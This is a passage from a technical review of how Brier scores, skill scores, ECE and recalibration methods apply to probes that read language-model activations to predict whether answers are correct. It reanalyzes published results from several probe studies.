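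The other convention concerns multiple-choice questions. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 language models 200 four-choice questions and had each model state the probability that its answer was correct. Someone who guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, and the honest probability is 0.25. The expected score is then 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, which is b(1 − b) with b = 0.25. Five of the 15 models scored worse than this. A model with a score of 0.22 would appear to beat chance if the reader had 0.25 in mind, but it would do worse than an honest guesser. (Brier's original formula, summed over all four options, gives the same guesser 0.75.)

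The value 0.1875 also applies to a truth probe that scores all four options of every question, because a quarter of those items are true. It does not apply to Bao and colleagues' MMLU items, because they kept only one of the three wrong answers to each question.

For a model that does better than guessing, 0.1875 answers only part of the question. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.103. A constant confidence of 0.827 in the same answers would have scored 0.143, so much of the distance from 0.1875 comes from the model's accuracy and not from its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105. The corresponding constant would have scored 0.208. The two Brier scores are almost equal, but the volunteer's confidence ratings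 improved far more on a constant. (The volunteer's accuracies in the four question categories average 66%, not 70.5%, which would make the improvement slightly larger.)

### The Brier skill score

The base-rate reference falls quickly as a test set becomes less balanced:

| Share of the more common label | Base-rate reference |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.0475 |
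| 99% | 0.0099 |

On a test set where 90% of the statements are true, a probe with a Brier score of 0.12 has less than half the error of always predicting 0.5, which scores 0.25. But it does worse than always predicting 0.9, which scores 0.09. The same probe can also have very different Brier scores on two test sets only because one has a larger share of true statements.

Weather forecasters deal with this by dividing by the reference. The Brier skill score is

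skill = 1 − (Brier score of the probe)/(Brier score of the reference).

A skill of 1 means that every probability equals its label. A skill of 0 means no gain over the reference, and a negative skill means that the reference does better. Skill has no lower limit. If the reference is the base rate of the test set, skill has the same formula as R² in regression, with the probabilities as predictions. Using the 1950 convention for both the probe and the reference doubles both Brier scores and leaves the skill unchanged.

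For probes tested on the same items with the same labels, the skill score gives the same ranking as the Brier score, since the probes share one reference. The skill score is useful for comparing results between test sets, but it is not strictly proper, because the division gives more weight to test sets whose labels happen to be lopsided. On a very small set, a probe's expected skill could therefore be slightly higher if it output something other than the true probability. This effect fades as the test set grows.

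### Skill on four sets of factual questions

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports Brier scores for a probe that reads the activations of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, just before the model answers. The label is whether the answer is correct, so the base rate is the model's accuracy. The main results do not include a chance baseline, but we can calculate one from the accuracies. On EntityQuestions, for example, the accuracy is 0.267, so the reference is 0.267 × 0.733 = 0.196. The probe's score of 0.097 gives a skill of 1 − 0.097/0.196 = 0.50.

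| Test set | Accuracy | Base-rate reference | Probe's Brier score | Skill over base rate | Skill over 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.198 | 0.081 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.196 | 0.097 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.246 | 0.177 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| SimpleQA | 0.066 | 0.062 | 0.076 | −0.23 | 0.70 |

The choice of reference matters most for SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that the model almost always gets wrong. The probe's Brier score on SimpleQA is the lowest of the four, so its skill relative to 0.25 is the highest, but its skill relative to the base rate is the only negative one. A predictor that outputs 0 for every answer would score 0.066 and beat the probe.

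This is unlikely to be due to sampling error. In a second evaluation with the same kind of probe, the Brier score on SimpleQA was 0.089, with a 95% interval from 0.080 to 0.099. The accuracy is uncertain by about 0.012, but even an accuracy of 0.078 would raise the reference only to 0.072. For Ministral-3-8B, the other model Xi and colleagues tested, the probe's Brier score on SimpleQA was 0.116, about twice the reference.

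A probe with negative skill can still be informative. The Qwen probe's AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.70, well above chance. Skill over the base rate equals resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty, apart from small within-bin terms. Here resolution was 0.004 and reliability 0.019, so miscalibration lowered the skill more than resolution raised it. The probabilities were probably too high, since 73.5% of the answers in the probe's training data were correct. Correcting them bin by bin would raise the skill only to about 0.07, because so few of the SimpleQA answers are correct and the probe separates them from the incorrect ones only moderately well.

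The reference must be computed on the same items as the score. Qwen's verbalized confidence had a Brier score of 0.532 on SimpleQA, but Xi and colleagues left out the roughly 15% of answers that came without a readable confidence. Excluding those answers raises the base-rate reference from 0.062 to 0.067, which gives verbalized confidence a skill of about −7. The probe is therefore a large improvement on verbalized confidence, although always predicting the base rate scores better than both.

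Pooling several test sets can make skill look higher than it is within a typical set. If we combine the four sets with equal weight, 37.6% of the answers are correct and the reference is 0.234. The probe's average Brier score is 0.108, which gives a pooled skill of 0.54. But a predictor that always output the accuracy of the set a question came from would score 0.175 and have a pooled skill of 0.25, even though it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones within any set. Calculating skill separately for each set removes this inflation.

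### When only the training share is published

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model's intermediate answers are correct. They report the share of correct answers for each data set but calculated it on the training data, so the share in the test data may differ.

We can recover the test share approximately from three figures that they do report. Accuracy A is the share of items that the probe classifies correctly, precision P is the share of items classified as correct that really are correct, and recall R is the share of correct items that the probe finds. If the test share is b, the probe misses b(1 − R) of all items and wrongly accepts bR(1 − P)/P. These errors must add up to 1 − A, so

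b = (1 − A)/[(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P].

Zhang and colleagues trained on the 1983 to 2024 exams from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and tested on the 2025 exam. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek, the test accuracy was 0.85, the precision 0.37 and the recall 0.38. This gives b = 0.15/1.267, or about 0.12, compared with 0.35 in the training data.

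The same calculation works for the model's other three test sets: school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and logic questions (KnowLogic).

| Test set | Correct in training data | Correct in test data, estimated | Brier score | Skill, estimated test share | Skill if the training share were the test share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71% | 71% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| MATH | 77% | 70% | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
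| AIME | 35% | 12% | 0.11 | −0.05 | 0.52 |
| KnowLogic | 44% | 45% | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

AIME has the lowest Brier score of the four, and its skill would also be the highest if calculated with the training share. Calculated with the estimated test share, its skill is about 0. It could be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.03 because the published figures have only two decimal places. The test set's size adds uncertainty, since it contains only 323 intermediate answers to 30 problems. Still, the skill cannot be near 0.5. On KnowLogic, the training and test shares agree, and the probe's Brier score is only about 7% better than that of a constant prediction.

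### The base rate that a deployed probe lacks

One can object that the base-rate reference is unfair because it uses the test set's labels, which nobody has when applying a probe to new questions. The designers of the Qwen probe could not have known that the model would get 93% of SimpleQA wrong.

The reference can instead use the base rate of the training data, which was known. A constant prediction r has a Brier score of (r − b)² + b(1 − b) on a test set with base rate b. With the training base rate, r = 0.735, the reference becomes 0.415 on EntityQuestions, 0.333 on NQ-open and 0.509 on SimpleQA, and the probe's skill rises to 0.77, 0.47 and 0.85 respectively. On TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, the skill stays at 0.59.

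These higher values reflect evidence in the activations that the SimpleQA questions were much harder than those in training. The probe's average output fell from around 0.73 on questions like those in training to at most 0.14 on SimpleQA. The 0.14 limit follows from the probe's ECE of 0.075 on SimpleQA, because the average probability cannot differ from the accuracy by more than the ECE. The drop is valuable to a user who does not know that the new questions are harder, but comparing the probe with the base rate does not count it.

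But the training base rate is a weak reference on unfamiliar questions, and it gets weaker the more they differ from the training questions. On SimpleQA, a constant prediction of 0.5, which uses no activations, has a skill of 0.51 over the training base rate. A high skill over the training base rate may therefore come more from the weak reference than from a good probe.

The information that the objection treats as unavailable is also cheap. Suppose a user grades m independent answers from the new population and then always outputs the share that was correct. The expected Brier score on further answers is

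b(1 − b)(1 + 1/m).

Predicting a constant base rate estimated from 50 graded answers gives an expected Brier score only 2% above the base-rate reference. On SimpleQA, even five graded answers would give an expected score of 0.074, slightly better than the probe's 0.076. The answers must come from different questions to count as independent.

The objection is strongest when the questions change without warning and nobody grades any answers, because then the training base rate may be all a user has. An evaluator always has the labels, because calculating a Brier score requires them. Publishing both the training and test base rates lets readers calculate skill relative to either one.

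## How probe training and recalibration change the scores

Two probes that rank every item in the same order can have very different ECEs and Brier scores, because both metrics depend on the probabilities the probes assign, not just the ranking. Training choices affect these probabilities, and so does recalibration, which fits a map from a probe's scores to probabilities using labeled items held out from training.

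### Three maps from score to probability

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve. If z is the probe's raw score, the new probability is

p = σ(az + c),

where the slope a and the constant c are the values that make the labels of the held-out items as probable as possible. For a probe that already outputs a probability, z is usually its log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)].

Temperature scaling uses a single number, T, and no constant:

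p = σ(z/T).

Temperature scaling moves probabilities toward 0.5 when the temperature is above 1 and away from 0.5 when it is below 1. A probability of 0.5 doesn't change, so temperature scaling can correct overconfidence but not a general tendency to score too high or too low.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of truth. It sorts the items by score and merges neighbors whose labels are in the wrong order, which gives the non-decreasing step function with the lowest squared error. For five items whose labels, from lowest score to highest, are false, true, false, true and true, it merges the second and third and outputs 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Because it is more flexible than Platt scaling, which fits only two numbers, it needs more data. In this example, two true items at the top were enough to produce an output of 1, and a later false item with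 a score that high would add a squared error of 1.

### What a map can change

The 20 statements used earlier have scores of 0.05, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.95, and the shares of statements that are true at those scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The best temperature for them is about 2.1, which changes the scores to 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80.

| | ECE, four bins | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before scaling | 0.125 | 0.216 | 0.75 |
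| After scaling | 0.001 | 0.200 | 0.75 |

(These values are optimistic, because the same labels serve for fitting and scoring.)

Because the recalibration map is strictly increasing, it keeps the items in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. Each equal-mass bin also keeps its items and its share of true statements, and only its mean probability changes. With equal-width bins, items can move between bins. Recalibration can lower the Brier score only by the part that comes from miscalibration, which is small here, but it can lower the ECE almost to 0.

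Isotonic regression has flat steps, so it is not strictly increasing and can create ties. In the example with five items, the AUROC rises from 0.83 to 0.92 because a pair in the wrong order becomes a tie, which counts as half right. On new items, ties can also lower the AUROC. Platt scaling can change the AUROC too if the fitted slope is negative, because it then reverses the order of all the items.

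These maps may not help on new items. In *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding*, Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang (2024) applied temperature scaling to the likelihoods that the older Meta model Llama2-7b gave its own answers. The scaling lowered the ECE from 0.112 to 0.079 on one set of trivia questions. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the ECE from 0.138 to 0.161 and the Brier score from 0.218 to 0.240.

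### Probes that need a map

A support vector machine outputs distances, which a fitted logistic function can convert to probabilities. With a slope of 1.5 and a constant of 0.2, for example, the function converts a distance of 2.4 to a probability of 0.98 and a distance of −1.3 to 0.15.

Platt scaling makes a mass-mean probe's probabilities independent of the scale of the activations. If the activations double, θ·h quadruples, but the fitted slope falls to a quarter, so every probability stays the same. The fitted constant also corrects for cases where θ·h = 0 is not the point at which true and false are equally likely. Platt scaling still assumes that the log-odds of truth increase linearly with θ·h.

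The labeled items for the fit must not come from the probe's training set. If a plane separates all the true training items from the false ones, the best slope on those items is infinite, and every output becomes 0 or 1.

Even a recalibration map that fits well applies only to the population it was fitted on. Suppose a map is fitted to statements about cities, where 50% of items with a score of 0 are true and 80% of items with a score of 1 are true. On exam questions, every score is 1 higher, for true and false items alike. An exam item with a score of 1 is then true half the time, but the map still gives it a probability of 0.8. The AUROC on the exam questions would not reveal the problem, because the shift doesn't change how the items are ranked.

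A recalibration map can also fail on data sets that were part of its fitting sample. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, fitted maps on training items pooled across data sets, covering tasks such as fact-checking and spotting deceptive behavior. They used confidence signals that need no access to activations, such as a model's stated confidence. The maps lowered the ECE on pooled test items to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the ECE within single data sets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18.

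Errors that cancel between data sets can produce this gap. If a map outputs 0.6 for equal numbers of items from two sets, and 80% of the items are correct in one and 40% in the other, the pooled ECE is 0 but the ECE within each set is 0.2. Chance also explains part of the gap, because single data sets are smaller than the pool. The test sets averaged about 280 items. At that size, with ten bins and evenly spread scores, even perfectly calibrated scores would have an average ECE of about 0.06.

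Such errors affect decisions. Shi and colleagues tested a system that chose between a human's answer and a model's by comparing their confidence. When a Platt-scaled neural-network probe supplied the model's confidence, the system chose the human's answer on every question in two data sets, because the probe's scaled probabilities there were always lower than the human's confidence.

### Weighting the examples in training

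When most training items are true, developers often give the true ones less weight so that the probe does not simply learn to answer "true", but this reweighting also changes the meaning of the output.

Suppose training multiplies the loss on true examples by k. Among items with a real probability q of being true, the true ones now carry a weight of kq and the false ones a weight of 1 − q. A strictly proper loss is then lowest at

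p = kq/(kq + 1 − q),

which is the same as

p/(1 − p) = k × q/(1 − q).

A weight of k on the true items multiplies the odds given by the probe's output by k. If 90% of the items are true, a weight of 1/9 makes the two classes count equally. An item with a real probability of 0.9 has odds of 9, which the weight reduces to 1, so the probe's output is 0.5.

To undo the weighting, divide the odds by k:

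q = p/[p + k(1 − p)].

With p = 0.5 and k = 1/9, this returns 0.9. The correction subtracts ln k from the log-odds, so Platt scaling can learn it through the constant c. Temperature scaling cannot, because it leaves the mistaken 0.5 unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues used such a weight for their probes of intermediate answers, multiplying the loss on correct answers by the ratio of incorrect to correct answers and by a second factor that they tuned. On MATH, where 77% of the training answers were correct for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the ratio is about 0.30. With that ratio alone, an answer with a 0.77 probability of being correct would get a score of 0.5.

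But that probe's ECE on MATH was only 0.03, so its average output was within 0.03 of the share of correct answers. The tuned factor probably canceled most of the weighting. Zhang and colleagues chose among probes by validation accuracy, which favors this cancellation because a fully weighted probe would lose accuracy by rejecting answers whose real probability of being correct is between 0.5 and 0.77.

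### Moving to a different base rate

Changing the share of true items has a similar effect. Researchers often train truth probes on pairs of one true and one false item. Suppose a probe trained this way correctly outputs 0.8 for some pattern of activations. The odds are 4 to 1, so the pattern is four times as common among true items as among false ones.

Now suppose that only 6.6% of the test items are true, as with Qwen3-14B's answers on SimpleQA. The prior odds of truth are then 0.066/0.934, or 0.071. By Bayes' theorem, the activation pattern multiplies these odds by four, which gives odds of 0.283, or a probability of 0.22, but the probe still outputs 0.8.

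For a training base rate b and a new base rate b′, the correction is

new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)]/[b/(1 − b)].

This also adds a constant to the log-odds. Weighting the two classes equally has the same effect as training on a balanced set. A developer who makes both corrections should therefore set b to the real share in the training data and divide by k separately.

The correction requires an estimate of b′. With fifty graded items and a share of 6.6%, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.035, so the corrected 0.22 could easily come out at 0.11 or 0.31.

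The formula also assumes that the probe's outputs for true items have the same distribution in both populations, that the same holds for false items, and that only the share of true items has changed. This assumption may fail on harder questions. On SimpleQA, the average output of Xi and colleagues' probe had already fallen to at most 0.14. Applying the formula with their training share of 73.5% would turn an output of 0.14 into 0.004, although 6.6% of the answers were correct. Fitting a new constant on graded items from the new population avoids correcting twice for the same drop.

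### Cross-entropy or Brier loss

Most probes minimize cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a true item and −ln(1 − p) for a false one. Others minimize the Brier score directly. Both losses are strictly proper, so with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible probe they lead to the same probabilities. They differ in how they treat confident mistakes:

| Probability given to a false item | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
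|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.98 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 1.00 |

Cross-entropy grows without limit, so a few mislabeled items can strongly influence the fit. The Brier loss is nearly the same for predicted probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared the two losses on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters solving hard mathematics problems. The probe is a small transformer that reads activations from each reasoning step and predicts whether the final answer is correct. The paper computed ECE with ten equal-width bins and averaged the AUROC and raw ECE over five training runs.

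| Model | Loss | AUROC | ECE before scaling | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Cross-entropy | 0.814 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| 4B | Brier | 0.811 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| 8B | Cross-entropy | 0.809 | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| 8B | Brier | 0.809 | 0.023 | 0.011 |

The choice of loss barely affected the AUROC. Cross-entropy had the lower ECE on the smaller model, but the Brier loss's raw ECE there had a standard deviation of 0.010 across runs, so the evidence for a real difference is weak. With 144,000 reasoning traces available, neither loss left much miscalibration for temperature scaling to remove.

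The cross-entropy probe was well calibrated but detected errors poorly. Among wrong 8B traces in which a single step had put the correct answer out of reach, the probe gave 81% a probability of at least 0.5. The overall ECE could stay low because only about 17% of all traces were wrong. Temperature scaling cannot reduce the 81% figure because it never moves a probability across 0.5.

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference between the losses. An LLM judge is a language model that decides which of two responses is better, and their linear probe predicts whether its verdict is right. For some data, a verdict is right if it agrees with a human preference rather than a fact. The probe outputs a weighted sum, cut off at 0 and 1, without a logistic function. They trained it on 4,000 verdicts with the Brier loss.

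They also trained probes with cross-entropy for three judges. On two datasets similar to the training data and on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark, the Brier loss gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy in eight of nine comparisons. For Llama 70B on JudgeBench, ECE was 0.062 with the Brier loss and 0.218 with cross-entropy. On RewardBench, which is easier, cross-entropy gave the lower ECE for all three judges. For Llama 70B, it was 0.065 with cross-entropy and 0.120 with the Brier loss.

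The comparison may not isolate the effect of the losses. Radharapu and colleagues say they used the probes' logits, clipped to between 0 and 1, as confidence scores. If they did this for the cross-entropy probes too, it would have distorted those probes' scores, because a logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5, not 0.

A change in base rate could explain the reversal on RewardBench. Llama 70B was correct about two thirds of the time on data like the training set and 89% of the time on RewardBench. A probe that learned the lower rate would tend to be underconfident on RewardBench, as Radharapu and colleagues found. Training with the Brier loss does not protect against such a change.

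Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang built a recalibration step into training. Their linear probe averages the activations over an answer's tokens and predicts whether the answer is correct, using squared error loss. They first trained several probes by cross-validation, sorted the training answers into ten bins by predicted probability, and replaced each answer's label with the share of correct answers in its bin. Training on these soft labels lowered the average ECE over five question sets from 0.080 to 0.054 and the average Brier score from 0.177 to 0.172.

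Overfitting is a more likely cause of the ordinary version's poorer calibration than the binary labels, which the researchers blame. The labels alone cannot be the cause, because average squared error with binary labels is lowest when the probe predicts the real probability. But the probe has thousands of weights, and each training set had at most 2,000 questions, so it could easily fit noise. A soft label averages over many answers, which leaves less noise to fit.

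### Linear and multi-layer probes

Overfitting probably also explains the large differences between types of probe in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026). Kale trained probes on 600 examples to predict whether a model's own answer was correct and tested them on 400. The ECEs below are for activations recorded after the answer, averaged over five open models.

| Probe | Factual questions | Logic | Mathematics |
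|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.104 | 0.153 | 0.224 |
| Ridge regression | 0.222 | 0.263 | 0.332 |
| Neural network, one layer | 0.331 | 0.451 | 0.481 |
| Neural network, two layers | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.478 |

A probe that scored every item 0 or 1 and was wrong 48% of the time would have an ECE of 0.48, so the neural networks were probably very confident and often wrong. Kale limited the more common label to 65% of the items in each data set, so a constant output of 0.5 would have an ECE of at most 0.15. Both neural networks did much worse than that in every domain, and logistic regression did worse in mathematics.

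The table appears to use raw outputs, so its scores reflect the probes' overconfidence as well as the information they extract. Recalibrating with a high temperature would remove much of the neural networks' ECE without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The result supports using logistic regression when there are few labels and no recalibration. It does not show that neural networks are worse in general, since they had lower ECE than logistic regression on other data.

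### The same signals before and after Platt scaling

Shi and colleagues compared two probes with four other confidence signals on answers from Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model. All six predict whether the model's answer matches the reference answer. One probe is a single linear layer, and the other is a neural network with two hidden layers. Three of the other signals are based on how much several sampled answers agree, and the fourth is verbalized confidence.

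| Signal | ECE, raw | ECE, scaled | Brier score, raw | Brier score, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Share of samples that agree | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Computed confidence | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.187 |
| Entropy of the answers | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |

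Entropy improves the most, but much of that improvement comes only from reversing its direction. Entropy is high when the sampled answers disagree, so it runs opposite to the probability of being correct, and Platt scaling corrects this with a negative slope. Computed confidence appears to be one minus the entropy, which would explain why the two have nearly the same scores after scaling. If so, reversing the direction alone lowers the ECE from 0.629 to 0.250.

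Scaling also changes the ranking by ECE. The neural-network probe has the lowest ECE before scaling. After scaling, computed confidence has the lowest and the linear probe has the highest. The linear probe has the best Brier score both before and after scaling, although its lead of 0.003 over computed confidence after scaling may be due to chance.

Comparing a scaled signal with a raw one can therefore be misleading. Scaled verbalized confidence has an ECE of 0.020 and the raw linear probe has an ECE of 0.141, yet both have a Brier score of 0.198. The probe separates right answers from wrong ones better, which makes up for its poorer calibration. Scaling the probe too lowers its Brier score to 0.184.

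Platt scaling can give even a worthless signal a low ECE, because the fitted slope is then close to 0 and every output is close to the base rate. Shi and colleagues conclude that pooled ECE after Platt scaling "mostly measures the fit".

The same problem arises when only the probe has learned from labels. On JudgeBench, Radharapu and colleagues' probe for Llama 70B had an ECE of 0.077, against 0.145 for the judge's verbalized confidence. The AUROCs were 0.581 and 0.580, so the probe was no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Its lower ECE probably came from learning how often the judge is right, and fitting a recalibration map to the verbalized confidence could have added the same information. Bao and colleagues' support vector machine may have had a similar advantage, because its probabilities came from Platt scaling, which is also fitted to labels.

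The raw comparison is worth reporting because verbalized confidence needs no labels, so many users would get its raw value. But anyone who can train a probe has labels, and a few hundred are usually enough to fit a recalibration map with two parameters. To find out which signal carries more information, the evaluator should fit the same kind of map to every method on the same held-out items, then compare Brier scores and AUROCs.

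## What has been measured on truth probes

Liu, Casper and colleagues in 2023 and Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang in 2024 made early measurements on models that are now old. Three later studies report both ECE and the Brier score. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and tested them on exam questions, trivia and summaries. Zhang and colleagues tested probes that evaluate a model's answers while it is still reasoning, and Xi and colleagues compared a probe with the confidence a model states in words.

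### From simple statements to questions and summaries

Bao and colleagues applied the four probes that they had trained on simple statements, without further training, to five test sets with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test set | What the probe scored | Source of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | The right option and one wrong option for each exam question | The model's own knowledge |
| TriviaQA | 20 answers per question, sampled from the model | The model's own knowledge |
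| SciQ | The right option and one wrong option for 1,000 science questions | A passage in the prompt |
| BoolQ | "Yes" or "no" to a question, with some answers flipped for balance | A passage in the prompt |
| XSum | Real summaries and summaries with invented content | A news article in the prompt |

They also varied the prompt. Some prompts contained only the question and answer to be judged, while others began with solved examples. On MMLU, one version had five correct examples and another had two correct and three incorrect ones.

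Adding examples to the prompt generally raised the AUROC, and incorrect examples helped almost as much as correct ones. The probes therefore seem to classify the last answer in the prompt and use the earlier ones as context. On MMLU and TriviaQA, however, more examples improved calibration only for the support vector machine on TriviaQA. On the datasets with a passage or article, accuracy rose but calibration got worse for logistic regression on SciQ and BoolQ, the multi-layer perceptron on BoolQ, and the mass-mean probe on XSum. Bao and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the cause.

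The training data make that likely. All four probes had an AUROC of 1 on held-out statements about animals, so the training set contained few statements for which a probe should have given a probability near 0.5. Training on such statements gives a probe little information about how uncertain its predictions should be on law exam questions.

The support vector machine did best overall on MMLU and TriviaQA, in both accuracy and calibration, and had the best Brier scores on the other three sets. It was also the only probe with Platt scaling, which Bao and colleagues fitted by five-fold cross-validation on the training statements, without labels from the test sets. They attribute its lead to the scaling and to a more accurate direction in activation space, but they did not scale the other probes, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

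Results were similar for Mistral-7B, a model from another family. Extra examples again improved calibration on TriviaQA only for the support vector machine. On BoolQ, listing the possible answers worsened both accuracy and calibration, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the model's weakness.

The ECE and Brier scores appear as bar charts without printed values, so they indicate the direction of differences but not their size. The error bars come from three training runs evaluated on the same test items, so they reflect variation in training the probe but not the sampling error of the test set.

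Probes trained on 70% of the MMLU items and tested on the other 30% generally had a lower AUROC than probes trained on the simple statements, even though a probe usually does better on the kind of data it was trained on. The pairing of answers may be part of the explanation. If the random split put a question's correct answer in the training set and its wrong answer in the test set, a probe that had memorized the question along with the label "true" would tend to give the wrong answer a high score. Splitting by question would avoid this.

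### Keeping only the answers above 0.5

Bao and colleagues also used the probe as a filter, keeping only the sampled TriviaQA answers to which the support vector machine gave a probability above 0.5. The filter kept 80.26% of the answers and raised the share of correct ones from 55.29% to 64.06%.

These three figures determine the rest. Per 10,000 answers:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
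| Kept | 5,141 | 2,885 | 8,026 |
| Rejected | 388 | 1,586 | 1,974 |
| All | 5,529 | 4,471 | 10,000 |

The filter kept 93% of the correct answers but removed only 35% of the wrong ones. About 20% of the answers it removed were correct.

A calibrated probe would give exactly these results if its average score were 0.64 above the threshold and 0.20 below it, so they do not show that the probe was badly calibrated. With a calibrated probe, a threshold of 0.5 ensures only that each kept answer is more likely right than wrong. Someone who wanted 90% of the kept answers to be correct would need a higher threshold, and calibration would let them choose it without testing thresholds on labeled answers.

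The gain in accuracy also has two possible sources. The probe might pick out the right answers to each question, or it might drop most of the answers to hard questions, which makes the remaining answers more accurate without improving the answer to any question. Bao and colleagues report only the total over all answers, which doesn't distinguish these cases. The data from Xi and colleagues, below, suggest that most of the gain comes from dropping hard questions.

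### Answers in the middle of reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought and often reach several answers before they settle on one. Zhang and colleagues cut these chains wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the intermediate answer from each piece and compared it with the known solution. Their probe reads the last layer's activation at the end of each piece and predicts whether that piece's answer is correct.

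They trained a separate probe for each of six models and four sets of problems, which are school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH and the harder AIME) and logic puzzles (KnowLogic). Their search also covered networks with a small hidden layer, but for 15 of the 24 combinations it chose a linear probe. Five of the models are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which learned from that model's written reasoning, and the sixth is QwQ-32B from Alibaba's Qwen team. Each cell gives the ECE and then the Brier score:

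| Problems | Llama-8B | Llama-70B | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.05 / 0.17 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.04 / 0.16 | 0.02 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.03 / 0.13 |
| MATH | 0.03 / 0.14 | 0.07 / 0.10 | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.10 |
| AIME | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.18 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.09 / 0.15 | 0.13 / 0.10 | 0.08 / 0.13 |
| KnowLogic | 0.07 / 0.23 | 0.03 / 0.19 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 0.06 / 0.21 | 0.10 / 0.19 | 0.03 / 0.15 |

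Most of the ECEs that Zhang and colleagues report are below 0.1, but three are 0.10 and three more are 0.13 or 0.14. They describe the ECEs as below 0.1 and every AUROC as above 0.7, but the Llama-8B probe has an AUROC of 0.67 on KnowLogic.

The high ECE values on AIME may be largely due to chance. For Qwen-32B, the test set has only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems. With ten bins and evenly spread scores, a perfectly calibrated probe would average an ECE of about 0.10 on 104 independent answers, and answers to the same problem are not independent. The measured 0.13 is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration. This explanation does not apply to the 0.13 for QwQ-32B on MATH if its test set is about as large as those of the other models, which have between 2,460 and 4,089 answers.

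A probe with a low ECE can also miss almost all errors. On GSM8K, the QwQ-32B probe has an ECE of 0.03 and classifies 83% of the answers correctly. But it finds 99% of the correct answers at a precision of 83%, so it classifies nearly every answer as correct. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averages 0.49 across the two classes. It works out to 0.90 for the correct answers, which leaves only about 0.08 for the wrong ones. Someone using the probe with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore find very few mistakes.

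### Moving a probe to other problems

Zhang and colleagues then tested each probe on the other problem types. For Llama-8B, probes trained on one of the two easier types of math problem performed only slightly worse on the other. The probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.04 on GSM8K, and the probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.08 on MATH.

The probe trained on logic puzzles ranked AIME answers about as well as the probe trained on AIME itself, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.80. However, its probabilities on AIME were poorly calibrated, and the ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.31.

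A change in the base rate would explain this. About 44% of the answers in the logic training data were correct, compared with an estimated 12% in the AIME test. If the probe's average output had stayed at 0.44, the ECE would have been at least 0.32, which is close to the 0.31 observed.

As a check, the table shows results for two other models, using probes trained on logic puzzles. The shares for the test sets are estimates from the published accuracy, precision and recall of the probes trained on each set. The difference is the distance between the test share and the share in the logic training data.

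| Model | Test set | Correct in training | Correct in test, estimated | Difference | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 44% | 71% | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B | MATH | 44% | 70% | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Llama-8B | AIME | 44% | 12% | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 21% | 63% | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Qwen-1.5B | MATH | 21% | 56% | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Qwen-1.5B | AIME | 21% | 15% | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
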